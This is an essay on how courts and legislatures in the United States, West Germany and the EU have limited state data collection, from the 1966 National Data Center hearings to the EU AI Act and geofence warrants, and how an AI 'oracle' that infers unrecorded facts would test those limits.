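Courts and parliaments independent of the ruler have sometimes stopped their own government from learning more about the population, or made it give up methods already in use. This happened several times in the United States between 1966 and 1978, and in West Germany in 1983. Later officials found ways around some of the limits. An oracle would strain the limits further, because most of them govern what a state may collect and keep, and an oracle could work out facts that nobody had recorded.

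### The National Data Center

In 1965 twenty US statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, describes how a committee of economists proposed a National Data Center to preserve this material and open it to researchers. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the president's budget office, endorsed the idea that December. He thought the most important task was to link records from different agencies.

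Members of Congress attacked the plan at hearings in the summer of 1966. Its supporters could not explain how it differed from a system for compiling a dossier on everyone, and Dunn later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". Representative Cornelius Gallagher accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but feared what an innocent statistical centre might become as officials added information over the years. A canon of Washington Cathedral asked what would happen if a tyrant gained control of the files, as had happened in the Netherlands in 1940. The budget office cut the plan back to samples and summaries and drafted a bill that never reached Congress. By 1970 it had dropped the project.

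Congress had prevented a single store of records, but agencies kept linking their separate records. The Census Bureau was already combining its data with tax and Social Security records. Cost probably limited such linking more than the hearings did. The bureau said in 1967 that it could not match most government records with the technology of the time, and that matching the rest would be very expensive. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) argues that private companies, which were already collecting data on individuals, expanded to fill the gap.

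### The Privacy Act, the Church Committee and the surveillance court

The dispute also contributed to the Privacy Act of 1974. By then a four-year Senate study had found 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, although some agencies had refused to reply. The act let citizens and permanent residents see and correct their records, made agencies publicly announce every system of records, and prohibited most disclosures without the person's written consent.

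The act has about a dozen exceptions. The widest, for "routine use", lets an agency share records for any purpose compatible with the one they were collected for, as long as it has published a notice. Agencies have interpreted "compatible" broadly, so the act made them disclose much of their sharing but seldom stopped it. It did give opponents of the 2025 plans to merge federal records grounds to sue.

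In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters over twenty years, and that the FBI had once kept a list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. FBI agents had also sent anonymous letters to break up the marriages of people they considered subversive, a method the Stasi used too.

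Congress then set up permanent committees to oversee the agencies and limited future FBI directors to ten years in office. The attorney general issued guidelines that required evidence of likely violence and lawbreaking before the FBI could open a full domestic security investigation. The FBI had more than 21,000 such investigations open in 1973 and fewer than 1,000 by late 1976.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, agencies needed approval from a special secret court to tap someone's phone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. They had to show probable cause that the person was working for a foreign power. This limit held fairly well until the attacks of September 2001, after which President George W. Bush secretly authorised taps without going to the court. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad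 from American companies without a warrant for each person. Messages that Americans sent to those foreigners went into the same database, and the FBI could search it for the Americans' names.

### The West German census

West Germany's parliament approved a census in March 1982 with almost no controversy, but a boycott movement appeared early the next year. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Census divides (and adds) West Germans*, more than 300 groups urged people not to answer the 32 questions. In a survey that autumn, 45 percent of people disagreed that everyone should fill in the form, as did 31 percent of those who supported the governing conservatives. Frohman (2012), in *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted*, attributes the opposition more to the spread of computers and databases than to memories of the Nazis, though protesters often spoke of both.

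The main legal objection was that the state could reuse census answers for other purposes. Municipalities could use them to correct their population registers, and statistical offices could pass individual answers, without names, to other authorities. Two weeks before the count, the Federal Constitutional Court stopped it with an injunction.

In its full decision, the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the court reasoned that people who do not know what the authorities have on record about them will avoid standing out, and may stay away from a protest if they expect officials to note who came. It derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personality. Under this right, individuals decide in principle who may have their data and for what purpose. The state can override the right only for an important public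 interest and under a clear law.

The judges upheld the census but struck down the provisions for sharing answers with registers and other authorities. They also ruled that the state may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has not yet defined, and that it must delete names and addresses from statistical records as soon as possible.

The government passed a revised law and held the census in 1987. About 1,000 boycott groups opposed it, and police in Rhineland-Palatinate alone carried out at least 150 raids. Frohman reports that state police forces entered boycotters in the national police database as potential political offenders, which was close to what the judges had warned about. But the ruling also led parliament to rewrite the laws on identity cards, archives and police data. It is also the basis of a more recent decision that bears directly on AI.

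In 2017 police in the state of Hesse bought software from the American company Palantir to search several databases at once. By late 2022 they were using it in about 14,000 cases a year. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that analysing stored data interferes with people's rights separately from collecting it, because analysis can produce new and more damaging knowledge. Extensive analysis therefore requires an identifiable danger to something very important, such as human life, unless the law narrowly limits the data and methods. Hesse's rule on preventing future crimes, which covered about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases, did not meet this standard.

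German legislatures have since authorised more of this analysis. re:publica's *Always more Palantir laws* lists Berlin and Baden-Württemberg as the latest states to do so. GFF, a civil liberties group involved in the 2023 case, says that even the new laws in Hesse and Bavaria fall short of the court's requirements, and has filed further complaints. A federal bill would extend such powers to criminal investigations. Brüning's *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (2026) criticises the bill for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval.

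### The ratchet theory

Alston and Carugati think that limits of this kind tend to weaken over time. They use "opacity" to mean how much of people's lives the state cannot see in practice. Opacity falls suddenly because officials adopt new technology before any law has authorised it. Courts and legislatures respond years later, after the police have acted on what they learned. The new rules usually cover future collection but not existing files. Data also reach agencies that the rules do not bind. For example, a recent lawsuit alleges that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities search state databases for years despite a state law meant to prevent such cooperation.

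Alston and Carugati accept that courts and legislatures can also restrict the state too much, but they argue that these errors are easier to undo, since an agency can start collecting information again. Suppose lawmakers make ten mistakes of equal size, five towards privacy and five towards visibility. If they later reverse four of the mistakes towards privacy but only one of those towards visibility, one mistake towards privacy and four towards visibility remain. The state then sees more than the lawmakers intended, even though they were not biased.

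Their best example is the collection of Americans' phone records, which show who called whom and when. Congress passed the law used to justify it in October 2001, and bulk collection was running under that law by 2006. A secret court renewed its approval more than thirty times. The public found out only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended bulk collection two years later. The narrower programme that replaced it still gathered more than 434 million records in 2018.

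A ratchet means that opacity keeps falling, and Alston and Carugati believe that it falls faster and faster. They point to Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017 that now has about 90,000 number-plate readers in some 6,000 American municipalities. The first comprehensive state law on such readers took effect in March 2026.

The history of the American intelligence agencies partly fits this theory. The CIA opened letters for two decades before Congress intervened, and the 1978 limits on wiretapping lasted only until the government badly wanted to remove them. But what later happened to the phone records counts against the theory. In 2018 the National Security Agency (NSA) began deleting all the call records it had received under the narrower programme, because it had no legal authority to receive some of them. It then shut the programme down, and Congress let the underlying power lapse in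 2020.

The National Data Center and the German census fit the ratchet theory worst, since opponents stopped both plans before officials could carry them out. Both were named public projects, and every West German household was about to receive a form. The theory seems to describe secret or gradual programmes much better than announced ones. It is also hard to test, because Alston and Carugati decline to say how much opacity is right. A surveillance law may survive for decades because nobody corrected an error or because most voters want it.

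An oracle would probably arrive gradually, as an upgrade to software the police already use. Hesse's police bought their analysis platform before the state legislature wrote a law for it, and households received no form to fill in.

### Not collecting and deleting

The history of persecution strongly supports not collecting sensitive facts at all. With a secret ballot, for example, no official can look up how a citizen voted, because no record connects the person to the vote. If the Dutch registers had left out religion, finding the country's Jews would at least have taken longer.

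An oracle would weaken this protection by guessing the missing fact. Suppose that 2 percent of a population belongs to a religious minority that the register does not mention. An oracle uses names, purchases and journeys to identify 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. About 65 percent of the people on its list would then belong to the minority. That is far less accurate than a card with a J on it, but a persecutor might think it good enough. Not collecting a fact still protects people well if the fact leaves few traces, such as a single vote or an opinion nobody has voiced.

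Limits on state records also do little good if companies collect the same facts instead. Alston and Carugati report that US immigration officials can use purchased utility records to locate three out of four adults. An article on TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, argues that limits on government surveillance cannot succeed without limits on commercial data collection.

Deletion comes later and is less reliable, since someone may have copied the records, as Dutch town halls did with their wartime lists. German courts enforce it nonetheless. JURIST's *Germany court rules parts of federal police surveillance law incompatible with constitution* (2024) reports a decision against the federal criminal police's broad powers to keep people's basic data. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that the new laws on police analysis are unconstitutional because they let the police pool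 data on victims, witnesses and bystanders indefinitely.

If an oracle reads the files only when somebody asks a question, deleting them and any summaries of them removes most of the information it can use. Deletion removes much less if developers have trained the oracle on the files, as Unit 8200 did with its recordings. A law could therefore ban training on personal records, which would be easier to enforce than a requirement to remove the information afterwards.

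### Keeping databases apart

In 1983 the German judges accepted the census partly because nobody could turn the answers into personality profiles. They said they would have judged differently if officials could link the answers to other agencies' records, for instance through a common personal identification number. An oracle could link records without such a number, by comparing names, dates and addresses. The practical obstacle that reassured the court would therefore be gone, and only the law would keep the records apart.

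Keeping records separate also has drawbacks. Between 2000 and 2007 a neo-Nazi group, the NSU, murdered ten people in several German states while police forces failed to connect the crimes. Hesse cited those failures to justify its platform. But linking the files of a few murder investigations is a much smaller step than pooling everything the police hold. The 2023 ruling allows for this difference by permitting broader use of a system when the law restricts which data go into it.

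Separate databases would still slow an oracle down if different institutions controlled them and each had to approve a request, but they would offer almost no protection if one official could open them all.

### Limiting purposes, and the European Union's bans

A rule that the state may use data only for the purpose it collected them for is weakest when it matters most. In 1942 Congress set aside the confidentiality of the American census. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for limits that exist only on paper. But in ordinary times officials usually obey such limits, and courts can enforce them.

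Purpose limits written for databases do not suit an oracle well, because the same system could answer a question about pensions and then one about protesters. The law would have to restrict the questions asked or the conclusions drawn. European law has begun to do this. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information which indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, deserves the same protection as information which states it explicitly.

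The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some uses. It bans social scoring systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics, if the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of their lives. It also bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and still applied in late 2026.

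These bans would apply to an oracle's answers even if nobody had ever recorded the characteristic in question, which makes them better suited to it than most older laws. But they have large gaps:

- The ban on crime prediction does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.
- Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined.
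- The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could ask an oracle who opposes the government without breaking it.

Most police analysis falls outside the bans. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says the German police tools usually count as high-risk AI, for which the act requires safeguards such as logging and human oversight.

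### Warrants

Police who need a warrant must convince a judge before they search. The rule in the 1978 act shows that this requirement can restrain even intelligence agencies for a long time. But the secret court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records, which shows that judges who hear only the government's side may approve a great deal.

American courts long held that people lose their privacy rights in information they give to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that principle again on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant ordering Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The first search covered 19 accounts, including Okello Chatrie's.

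The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the court ruled six to three that people keep their right to privacy in their phone's location, even if they have switched on Google's location history. The court's 2018 decision on phone companies' records concerned days or months of data. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the new ruling concerned only a few hours.

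The majority left the lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid. A traditional warrant names a person or a house, but the one in *Chatrie* named a place and was used to find out who had been there. Many questions to an oracle would take the same form, such as which people in a city fit a certain description. If courts accept such warrants easily, a judge's approval of one question could expose everyone in the database.

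Warrants also offer less protection once the government has the data. American judges disagree about whether officials need a new one to search their own files. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search the Section 702 database for an American's messages. Germany's 2023 ruling is clearer, because the court treated every such analysis as a new intrusion. But the German court did not decide whether existing safeguards are adequate for self-learning AI, since the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

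### Logging and auditing questions

The best evidence on audits also comes from the Section 702 database. Government reviewers found that FBI staff had misused it more than 278,000 times, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. In one case, an analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then changed its system so that staff had to opt in to searching the database, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

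Searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023. More than half of the earlier total came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, so the new rules cannot account for the whole decline. Reviewers discovered the abuse only because the system had recorded each search.

This safeguard suits an oracle unusually well. Even if the oracle infers something that appears in no file, the log can show who asked for it. A second AI system could read millions of questions and flag suspicious ones for human auditors. However, an audit finds abuse only after it has happened, and the FBI's auditors worked in a country where judges and members of Congress could demand changes.

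### Refusal by suppliers, and encryption

Companies have cooperated with governments more often than they have refused. The Church Committee found that three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams over about thirty years. A refusal like Anthropic's can delay a government and alert the public, but it cannot stop a state that has another supplier or its own model.

A company can do more by making itself unable to help. In 2020, American police sent Google more than 11,000 requests like the one in *Chatrie*. Google later moved people's location histories from its own servers to their phones, so it no longer had a central store to search. This made the technique largely obsolete before the Supreme Court ruled on it.

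End-to-end encryption works on the same principle. Only the sender and the recipient have the keys to a message, and the company that carries it sees meaningless characters. Modern messaging apps also use a new key for each message, so a thief who steals one key can read very little. An oracle could not work out the message by reasoning, because without the key the characters reveal practically nothing about the words.

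Governments have therefore pressured the companies. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case when another firm found a way in. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for stored data from British users, after the British government reportedly demanded access.

Encryption usually does not hide who writes to whom and when, and an oracle might identify the organiser of a group from that alone. The police can also read encrypted messages by seizing an unlocked phone or persuading one member of a group chat to show them.
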